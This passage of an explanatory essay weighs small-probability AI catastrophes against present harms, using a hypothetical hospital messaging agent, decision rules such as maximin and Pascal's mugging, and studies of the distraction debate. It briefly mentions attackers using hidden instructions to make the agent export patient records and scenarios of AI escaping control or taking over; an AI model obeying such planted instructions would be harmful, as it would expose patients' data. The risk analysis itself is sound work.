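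A stronger reply is that people who refuse to estimate a probability still have to decide what to do first, and their choice implies a view of the odds. Suppose the hospital team considers D, the theft of the whole database, as bad as 1,500 cases of serious harm to patients, and thinks a week's work could fix either D or B, which seriously harms about 15 people a year. Starting with B then makes sense only if the chance of the theft is below 1 in 100 a year. The team's estimate of 1 in 5,000 over five years is about 1 in 25,000 a year, so B would still come first even if that estimate were nearly 250 times too low.

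An unreliable estimate can therefore be good enough for some decisions. It doesn't help when the plausible range includes the point where the decision would change, as it often does for catastrophes with very high stakes. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) is far too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk, but still sees a case for involving other mathematicians, because cutting the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation avoids estimating the total risk, but it needs an estimate of how much mathematicians could reduce it, which is no easier to check.

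### How forecasters have done so far

Forecasters have no track record on AI catastrophes, but they do have one on AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of developments. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

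Todd's forecast for mathematics was little better. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but models reached 94% by September.

Forecasters did better in other reviews. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked for predictions of AI test scores at the end of 2025. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions, 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Nobody can tell whether that is a good record without a stated probability for each prediction, since getting half right might be impressive if the predictions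 were bold.

These results weaken one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk to the AI experts' higher ones. If superforecasters expected AI to improve much more slowly than it has, they may also have underestimated its dangers. But predicting how fast AI improves is different from predicting the harm it does. Most forecasters, including Todd, greatly underestimated how fast models would improve but correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

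The hacking scores are probably the most relevant part of this record for the hospital. When the team put the chance of a successful manipulation within five years at 1 in 50, it was guessing about the attackers' tools as well as the agent's weaknesses. If the team assumed those tools would improve as slowly as forecasters expected, its estimate is too low.

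## Whether a small chance of disaster should come first

The hospital team thinks the theft of its whole database is very unlikely, but suspects its estimate is too low and can't say by how much. It still has to decide what to give up now to prevent the theft. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed rules for choices like this one, and the rules differ most when a terrible outcome has a small or unknown probability.

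### Three rules and a month without the agent

Suppose a security consultant tells the hospital to switch the agent off for a month while engineers rebuild its export tool. Nobody could use the agent to steal records during that time. But the nurses would have to answer 2,000 messages a day themselves, and they can manage only 1,200. After a week, 5,600 messages would be waiting, and if the nurses took them in order, a new one would wait more than four days. If two messages a day describe an emergency, 60 unmarked emergencies would enter the queue during the month. Some of those patients would give up waiting and call an ambulance, so the team guesses that only 30 of the 60 would come to serious harm.

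If the agent stays on, the team expects about 1.6 cases of serious harm that month. Worse answers in a second language account for 1.25 of them. Missed emergencies add 0.3, even if the nurses have stopped checking and the agent misfiles one in 200. The theft adds only 0.005, because the team counts it as 1,500 cases but puts its chance in any one month at about 1 in 300,000.

| | Agent stays on | Agent off for a month |
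|---|---|---|
| Expected cases of serious harm | 1.6 | 30 |
| Worst outcome, in cases of serious harm | About 1,500 | 60 |

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) defines maximising *expected value* as multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and picking the option with the highest total. Following this rule, the hospital would leave the agent on.

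Under *maximin*, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They need to rank the outcomes but don't need to know their probabilities. Since 60 cases are less bad than 1,500, the hospital would switch the agent off. About 30 patients would probably come to harm so that the hospital could avoid a 1 in 300,000 chance of theft.

The *precautionary principle* has no agreed wording. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The Wingspread statement of 1998 is stronger, calling for precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. If the hospital borrowed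 the Rio version, its managers could no longer answer the consultant with "nobody has ever done this", but they could still argue that a month without the agent costs too much. Under the Wingspread version, they would have to justify using the agent.

Neither version is exact enough to calculate with, and attempts to make the principle exact can lead to opposite choices. In an example from the philosopher Hansson, a lake is dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the lake's death as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The lake might die even with the iron, so the worst outcome of adding it is −17, compared with −12 for doing nothing. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing. Another rule, *minimax regret*, compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight. Adding iron could turn out at most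 5 points worse than the alternative, and doing nothing could turn out 7 points worse, so this rule favours adding iron. Both rules have defenders who consider theirs the precautionary one.

### The argument for avoiding the worst case

Few people defend maximin for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in his 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*, defends it only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

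1. Nobody can put a trustworthy probability on the possible outcomes.
2. The people choosing care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
3. The risky option has an outcome they can hardly accept.
4. The threat is realistic.
5. They should therefore choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one, you receive $100 or someone shoots you. In the other, you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone would take the second gamble, because an extra $50 isn't worth any real chance of being shot. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that the answer could change if you knew the first gamble paid out 99.99999% of the time.

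The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Some economists argue that the distinction doesn't matter, because anyone who makes a choice acts as if they had assigned probabilities. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his Labradors' choices, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He thinks the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years may be uncertain in Knight's sense, because he sees no basis for choosing between 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%.

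But he also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare. More often, people can put a chance within a range, such as 1% to 5%, and that may be enough to decide. In the hospital's case, leaving the agent on has the lower expected harm unless the chance of a theft during the month is above about 1 in 50. To justify leaving it on, the team needs a reason to think the chance is below 1 in 50, even if it can't tell whether the true figure is 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 300,000. Six months without a theft doesn't provide that reason. The team would have to argue from the steps an attacker must complete, and other people could at least check that argument.

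The condition that little is lost by avoiding the worst case seems the hardest to meet for AI as a whole. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. If precautions were nearly free, the argument would be trivial, because nobody needs a philosophical principle to justify paying $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe.

He also imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser but still very bad dangers, some with a 90% chance of happening. Under maximin, it might spend everything on the first catastrophe and have nothing left for the dangers that are almost certain. Similarly, an audit team that spent all its weeks on the theft would have no time left for failures that are almost certain.

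The charge of triviality is less convincing, because people often fail to take easy precautions. The hospital could disconnect the export tool and have staff send files to other clinics by hand. At worst, a file would arrive late. The agent would still sort messages, but an attacker could no longer make it send out the database.

To judge whether an outcome is unacceptable, Sunstein would ask how much worse it is than the worst outcome of the alternative. If one option's outcomes range from −6 to 15 and another's from −5 to 10, maximin selects the second because its worst outcome is less bad. That is sensible only if the step from −5 to −6 is something like the difference between life and death. For the consultant's plan, the alternative to a stolen database is 60 emergencies in an unread queue, which the hospital can hardly accept either. So Gardiner's argument supports disconnecting the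 tool but does not clearly support switching off the agent.

Hopster observes that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that the threat must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched fantasies. This condition is in tension with the claim that the probabilities are unknown, since calling a threat unrealistic implies that its probability is very low. Sunstein suggests that Gardiner must mean that we can sometimes recognise that one outcome has a trivial chance even when we can't estimate the chances of others. That seems fair, since a team that doesn't know the odds of a cyberattack can still dismiss the story in which every patient stops taking their medicine.

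Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions. Sunstein says the crops now look badly out of date as an example, which is a reason to be cautious when anyone claims that a new technology meets them. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does.

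### When precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option. If the hospital must prevent any possible health risk, however speculative, it can't leave the agent on, because someone might steal the records, or switch it off, because messages about emergencies would wait unread.

Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacks a version hardly anyone holds. They say that most versions apply only to severe threats, and that the dangers of acting and of doing nothing are rarely equal. This reply works for asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of harm until it was too late for many people. It doesn't help the hospital much, because both of its dangers are severe. The team has to decide by comparing them, and the principle adds little to that comparison.

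Sunstein also explains why precaution often seems to give clear advice anyway. People with strong feelings about an outcome respond to how bad it is and hardly notice how likely it is, which he calls *probability neglect*. They picture one danger vividly and overlook those that the precaution creates. For example, a stolen database is an obvious news story, but the coverage may never mention patients who deteriorate while waiting for a reply.

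People can also give catastrophic risks too little weight. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends precautions against catastrophe partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and because politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) later calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but attractive under some conditions. His 2024 essay, however, supports strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

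The security expert Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, is less patient. When a conference moderator asked for nightmare scenarios, Schneier's was "that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios". He makes four objections:

- Worst-case thinking covers only half of a cost-benefit analysis.
- It wrongly requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare is impossible.
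- It can support any position or its opposite. If planes fly near volcanic ash, they may crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs may not arrive in time for transplants.
- It treats ignorance as a reason to act, so imagination takes the place of evidence.

These objections are strong against people who imagine the worst and then act as if it were certain. Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, cites the "1% doctrine" associated with former US vice president Dick Cheney, which treated a 1% chance of some threats as a certainty. This overstates the expected harm a hundredfold.

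The first and third objections mostly don't apply to Gardiner's argument, since he considers what would be lost by taking the precaution and requires that the alternative's worst outcome be tolerable. Schneier's point about proof is harder to apply. He thinks that people who propose a change should have to justify it. That burden fell on the people who wanted the agent before the hospital bought it, but now that the agent has run for six months, it falls on the consultant who wants to switch it off, even though the export tool is no safer.

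### What is possible and what deserves a look

Schneier complains that "possibilistic thinking" has displaced thinking about probabilities, but the sociologist Clarke (2005), in *Worst Cases*, wants more of this worst-case thinking, which puts the consequences first. Clarke argues that people have come to equate reason with probability, so they consider it irrational to worry about a nuclear meltdown or a months-long power failure.

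In an interview about the book, Clarke presents this as a balance to probabilistic thinking, not a replacement for it. Airline passengers know that a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know what happens if the plane gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet. Clarke thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the odds and the consequences. Nobody calls people irrational for buying life insurance, even though they don't expect to die today.

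Insurance is a good example of caring more about severe losses than an average would justify, but not of ignoring probabilities, because insurers know the death rates well and few customers would pay ten times the usual premium. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for pessimism that are easy to confuse here. Someone may assume unfavourable odds because nobody knows the real ones, or may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when the odds are known. The case for insurance rests on the second reason, so it would still hold if the hospital learned the exact chance of a theft.

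Clarke's most persuasive case is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Officials acted as if nobody could have foreseen the flood, but according to Clarke, engineers already had ways to keep the water out and researchers could say how many residents wouldn't leave. The case shows the harm that can follow when people refuse to imagine a disaster. However, Clarke himself calls the flood "predictable and predicted", so it is a weak argument for giving priority to improbable disasters.

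Price (2023) makes a narrower claim in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to commentators who dismissed existential risk from AI as a distraction from present harms. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show that how much proof people demand depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while criminal courts let some guilty people go in order to convict as few innocent ones as possible.

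Price's principle follows from expected value. If missing an emergency is 10,000 times as bad as making a nurse read one message needlessly, the agent should flag any message with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of describing an emergency. But two of the hospital's 2,000 daily messages are emergencies, so the average message has a 1 in 1,000 chance, ten times the threshold. The agent would flag nearly everything, and the nurses would be back to an unsorted queue. Applying such a low threshold to one message or scenario takes little work, but applying it to thousands can overwhelm a team. Price accepts that time and money are finite, but the principle gives no guidance on what to do when too many dangers exceed the threshold.

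His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. As with Katrina, the people who understood the danger did not think it was remote, so the example is more about whose estimate to believe than about how to treat a tiny probability.

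For AI that could threaten humanity, Price proposes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight. It could be one model, one year or the whole development of AI, and the limit would mean something very different in each case.

### Pascal's mugging

If the probability needed to justify attention keeps falling as the stakes rise, a large enough disaster can warrant attention at any probability. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) illustrates this with a story in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion,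 so the expected gain is 100 happy days against a loss of one. Because he is committed to maximising expected value, Pascal hands over his wallet.

The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* points out that the puzzle doesn't depend on infinity, because the payoff is finite. The mugger can make a bigger promise just as easily as a smaller one. Someone at the hospital could do the same by claiming that the agent has a one-in-a-trillion chance of setting off events that prevent 10,000 trillion future lives. The expected loss would be 10,000 lives, and every other failure on the team's list would look negligible. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes such claims harder to dismiss by replacing the magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a tiny chance that buying a stranger a pint will affect it.

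Philosophers have proposed several limits, and each has a cost:

| Limit | Why Pascal can keep his wallet | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the value of any outcome | Beyond some point, extra happy days add almost nothing | Another person's suffering doesn't seem less bad because many others suffer too |
| Ignore very small probabilities | 1 in 10 quadrillion counts as zero | The answer can depend on how someone divides up the outcomes |
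| Lower the probability as the promise grows | A promise ten times as large becomes ten times less believable | A real danger may get dismissed because it is large |
| Consider the opposite possibility | Another stranger might reward him just as richly for refusing | The evidence sometimes favours one side |
| Demand a credible path | Nobody can explain how the magic works | Somebody has to judge what is credible |

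The third limit in the table comes from the economist Robin Hanson. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who invented the thought experiment, objected that this limit could penalise claims that are probable enough to deserve attention.

Ordinary caution about risk is not on the list because it makes the problem worse when the possible outcome is a disaster. In Yudkowsky's original version, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, and a person who is especially averse to terrible losses has even more reason to pay. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on the standard theory, resisting threats of very large losses would take an extreme appetite for risk.

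They also explain why every limit has a drawback. Suppose you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 0.999, then for one for 100 years that is 0.1% less likely to work than that, and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them your chance of living is less than one in 10²¹. A theory that accepts every exchange is reckless, but one that refuses at some point is timid, because it turns down an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if each ticket is better than the one before, the last must be better than the first.

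Working teams probably use one limit most, which is to ignore small probabilities, as *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* recommends. The hospital team already drops scenarios with a chance below 1 in 1,000. Suppose an attacker could steal the database by any of 20 separate routes, each with a chance of 1 in 5,000. The team would drop all 20, even though their combined chance is about 1 in 250. It can avoid this mistake by applying the cut-off to the total chance of losing the database. Beckstead and Thomas propose a more careful version along these lines, which gives almost no weight to the most extreme outcomes at either end. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either still gives in to some muggers or leads to circular preferences.

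Price thinks the mugging is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is true of the figures experts give, though it's unclear how much to trust them. The hospital's 1 in 5,000 isn't a mugging either, because the team can find the agent's permission to read every record, test the export tool, and ask when the network's block was last down. The colleague with the one-in-a-trillion story can offer nothing similar to check, and could just as plausibly claim that switching the agent off would cause the catastrophe.

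## The dispute between speculative catastrophes and measurable present harms

The hospital team can set aside its colleague's one-in-a-trillion story because nobody can check any part of it. Some researchers would set aside most talk of AI catastrophe for the same reason. They often add that such talk takes attention and money away from people AI is already hurting, such as patients who get worse answers in their second language. These two charges need separate answers because even a credible danger can take up so much of a team's time that patients suffer, and a far-fetched one does little damage if the team quickly dismisses it.

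### Whether speculation can guide ethics

The charge of speculation is older than the current argument about AI. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, brought it against people who discussed the ethics of nanotechnology by debating immortality and machines that read thoughts. He criticises writers who begin with an "if" about a technology that may never be possible, then drop the "if" and end with a "then" that demands attention now. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". For example, if scientists could stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. Without the "if", this becomes the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder.

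A steady trend makes it easy to forget that a future technology is only a possibility. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that the trend doesn't lead to transmitting thoughts, because spelling out words by concentrating is too different.

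He treats global warming differently. He argues that people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, instead of debating the ethics of life under water. So he accepts thinking about the future, but wants people to start from present conditions and ask whether those make the "if" likely.

AI was one of Nordmann's examples, and later progress has made it less convincing. Bostrom had written in 2006 that nobody could safely assume that human-level AI would not exist in 2050, so people should consider the possibility. Nordmann thought this treated a lack of certainty as a reason to take something incredible seriously. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

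One of Nordmann's tests has held up better. He suggests that we can judge whether a scenario is reasonable by asking whether it underlies research that someone is paying for today. AI companies now spend heavily on systems that help to build their successors, so the scenario of losing control of such a system passes the test.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) update Nordmann's charge in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little to support them. Some writers tied the danger to machines becoming conscious, and one expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Few considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. But the reviewers searched only two databases of journal articles and acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. The review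 shows that weak arguments get through peer review, but it is less informative about the best arguments, which may have appeared elsewhere.

A complete ban on speculation would also keep a committee from preventing the first case of any harm, and would force it to ignore unlikely disasters that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would count. Early warnings about bias in machine learning were partly forecasts too. They probably prevented some of the harm they described, which makes them look exaggerated in hindsight. Product teams still sometimes dismiss such harms as hypothetical.

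How much speculation is acceptable depends on its purpose. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* allows extreme examples in basic moral philosophy if there is good reason to think a principle should hold even in extreme circumstances. In applied ethics, unrealistic scenarios are harder to justify and can do harm by diverting attention from urgent problems. Grunwald takes a middle position. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people are clear about what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he would call it exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

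Speculation is a serious objection to the hospital scenario in which every patient stops taking their medicine, but a much weaker one to the database theft, because the team can check each step of the theft. Many AI takeover scenarios fall somewhere in between. The more they depend on abilities that no system has shown, the less useful they are to an assessor.

### Who sets the agenda

A danger can be real and still get too much attention. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that headlines about extinction push aside questions about who benefits from AI and who bears its burdens, though they don't claim that catastrophe is impossible.

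They first argue that the public shouldn't rely on AI companies for ethical guidance, because the companies profit from AI and this conflict of interest can bias even sincere executives without their noticing. Suppose the supplier of the hospital's agent offered to pay for a study of how future agents might escape human control. The supplier might be right to worry, but the hospital would be discussing future agents instead of the one it had bought, and nobody would have asked the supplier about the agent's error rates for second-language patients.

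Jecker and colleagues also object that too narrow a range of people sets the agenda. Many of the warnings come from the technology industry and from *effective altruism*, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often give great weight to the far future. A magazine profile they cite describes the typical member as a white man in his twenties with a university degree, living in North America or Europe. Such a group may struggle to speak for all of humanity. In Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access according to a 2018 report, the average household left no digital data for an AI system to learn from. Someone there might worry more about being excluded than about humanity dying out.

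The harms they consider neglected are algorithmic bias, false information that AI systems invent, the displacement of creative work, misinformation, and threats to privacy. Some of their examples resemble the hospital's failure B. In a preliminary study, the language model GPT-4's diagnoses and treatment recommendations varied with the patient's race or gender.

They also argue that it would be inconsistent to halt AI while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, which may be at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity. This is less convincing than their other points, because governments could also become consistent by doing more about the other threats.

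The argument about motives has limits too. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. A company's interests also don't all favour alarm, which may drive away customers and lead legislators to regulate. The point about the agenda is harder to answer, because it requires only that the people who choose the topic rarely suffer the present harms, even if they are right about extinction.

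### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics usually make the charge of distraction in interviews and opinion pieces, where they can leave some of the steps out. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
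2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | Main reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
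| Executives dominate policy debates | Executives have done so in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down |
| Companies frame discussion around future risks | There is limited evidence of this, and companies respond to present harms that damage their brands, as when Google switched off an image generator that gave biased and inaccurate results |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

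They also reject the second premise as it stands. Attention isn't always *zero-sum*, meaning that more for one subject needn't mean less for another. Thinking about a very large danger may even lead people to consider many smaller ones that could contribute to it. But they accept that some trade-offs exist. Someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve little. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

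One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That affiliation is a reason to check the argument, just as an executive's position is a reason to check the executive's warning.

Some of the replies have since weakened. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly warned about grave dangers from AI within a few days of each other, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). These warnings make it harder to argue that company leaders seldom draw attention to future risks. Since Newsom's veto, California has also passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk.

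Critics also need to prove less than the reconstruction requires. They could give up all four effects and still point out that a foundation with a fixed budget has less for research on bias if it spends more on preventing extinction. Even if interest in present harms has held steady or grown, there may still have been a distraction, because interest might have grown faster if people had talked less about extinction. An experiment can make that comparison on a small scale by choosing at random who reads about extinction.

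### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, run online with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

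In each experiment, participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

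Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
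| Their likelihood (ten-point scale) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (ten-point scale) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (adjusted p = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the larger third study. The rise of 0.18, which counts against the argument, was the only result in the table that remained significant after correction. In the third study, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

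This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or job losses. It can't show what happens after years of such headlines. The participants also didn't have to choose between dangers, since they could rate every one at 10. At the hospital, a manager who had just read about stolen databases could give failure B a 9 for impact and still assign the whole month's testing to the export tool.

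The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from the study that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because critics have complained mainly about funders, regulators and researchers, and the experiments didn't measure what any of them did.

People who want the public to act on AI risk may have a different reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages are about parts of daily life such as jobs, relationships and mental health. The paper supports the second claim with a test of messages on 1,063 people.

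### Research, law and money

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched about 102,000 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences for terms associated with AI safety or AI ethics. They then had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,959 used only ethics terms, 2,874 used only safety terms and 609 used both.

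These totals don't suggest that safety has crowded ethics out of the conferences, but they are weak evidence either way, because a different choice of sources might have changed the balance considerably. Two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, fairness and society, and together they published almost 1,500 papers before any filtering. The one that specialises in secure and trustworthy machine learning published 130. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and company reports.

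Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations among researchers with at least two papers were between people in the same field. If specialists had chosen co-authors at random, the figure would have been about 50%. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random.

The 83.1% figure is less stark than it looks because 51% of these researchers had used terms from both fields. The published percentages are exactly consistent with leaving out all collaborations that involve this mixed group. The "mixed" label is loose, since one ethics term in an otherwise technical paper is enough to qualify. Still, the figure describes how rarely specialists collaborate across fields, not how divided researchers are overall. Even a complete split wouldn't demonstrate distraction, because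 two groups can ignore each other without taking anything from each other.

Both sides cite a Californian bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of AI models and made large companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues treat the bill as a sign that fear of extinction is shaping policy, partly because the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public statement on extinction risk, helped draft it. Swoboda and colleagues treat Governor Newsom's veto as a sign that politicians still take a balanced view. Newsom objected, among other things, that the bill overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised models.

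A law focused on catastrophe can leave out present harms. SB 53, which did become law, defines catastrophic risk in a way that excludes failure B, however many hospitals use the agent. But other laws can cover what this one omits. To show that catastrophe distracts legislators from present harms, a critic would need evidence such as a bill on biased medical software that legislators dropped because they had spent their time on catastrophe.

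There is even less evidence about funding. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report complaints that people worried about extinction are better at recruiting students and getting allies into influential positions, and that they attract funding. Some people worried about extinction deny any imbalance. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but this doesn't show how much they would have received without the concern about extinction. A better test would be to follow individual funders for several years and see whether their grants for work on bias shrank as their grants for work on catastrophe grew.

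Showing that AI safety takes money from research on present AI harms requires establishing where the money came from. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asks why an effective altruist would buy anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". If donors give to AI safety instead of malaria prevention, people alive today lose out, but researchers who study biased algorithms may lose no funding.

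Public attention to one harm may not reduce attention to others, but time a team spends testing for one harm nearly always leaves less for the rest. If the hospital spends one of its two remaining weeks on the export tool, it has only one left for everything else.

### When present harms lead to catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the assumption behind this dispute that present harms and catastrophes are different things. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A *decisive* risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until it can't withstand the next shock. If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that critics want to put first are also early stages of the catastrophe that the other side fears.

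*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) develops a related idea without relying on superintelligence. Bales assumes that many governments and companies still share power, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Bales argues that AI causes several kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, easier access to weapons, accidents and unemployment, and that these harms interact, making their combined effect much worse than the sum of their separate effects. Bales then argues that the combined harm causes or amounts to a catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

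The hospital is a small example of how two problems can interact. A few misfiled emergencies do little damage while nurses read everything, and it would do no damage for nurses to stop reading if the agent never made a mistake. Together, the two problems raise the number of missed emergencies from about one every 14 years to three or four a year.

That makes the second part of Bales's argument easy to believe. The third is much harder to believe, because many harms can interact without destroying humanity's potential. Bales claims only that this outcome is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong, setting aside, for instance, the possibility that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers. Harms can also prompt repairs. A hospital that loses 300 records will probably fix its export tool before anyone steals the other 399,700.

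Accepting the argument wouldn't end the dispute either, because it changes which present harms matter most. Failure B harms patients directly but does little to make the other failures worse. Failure E, in which nurses stop reading messages, harms nobody by itself, but it makes missed emergencies far more common and means that the people most likely to notice an attacker's hidden instructions are no longer looking. Someone who wants to reduce harm now would start with B, while someone who fears that harms will accumulate would probably start with E. Neither would be preparing for a decisive catastrophe that arrived without build-up.

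### Harms that change category

A harm classed as speculative can also become measurable once someone collects the right data. Failure B would have affected patients from the agent's first day, but until someone counted errors by language, it had no recorded instance and so appeared as speculative as the theft of the database.

The team can still count only B's bad answers. Its figure of 15 serious cases a year is an estimate, and someone would have to follow the patients to measure them properly.

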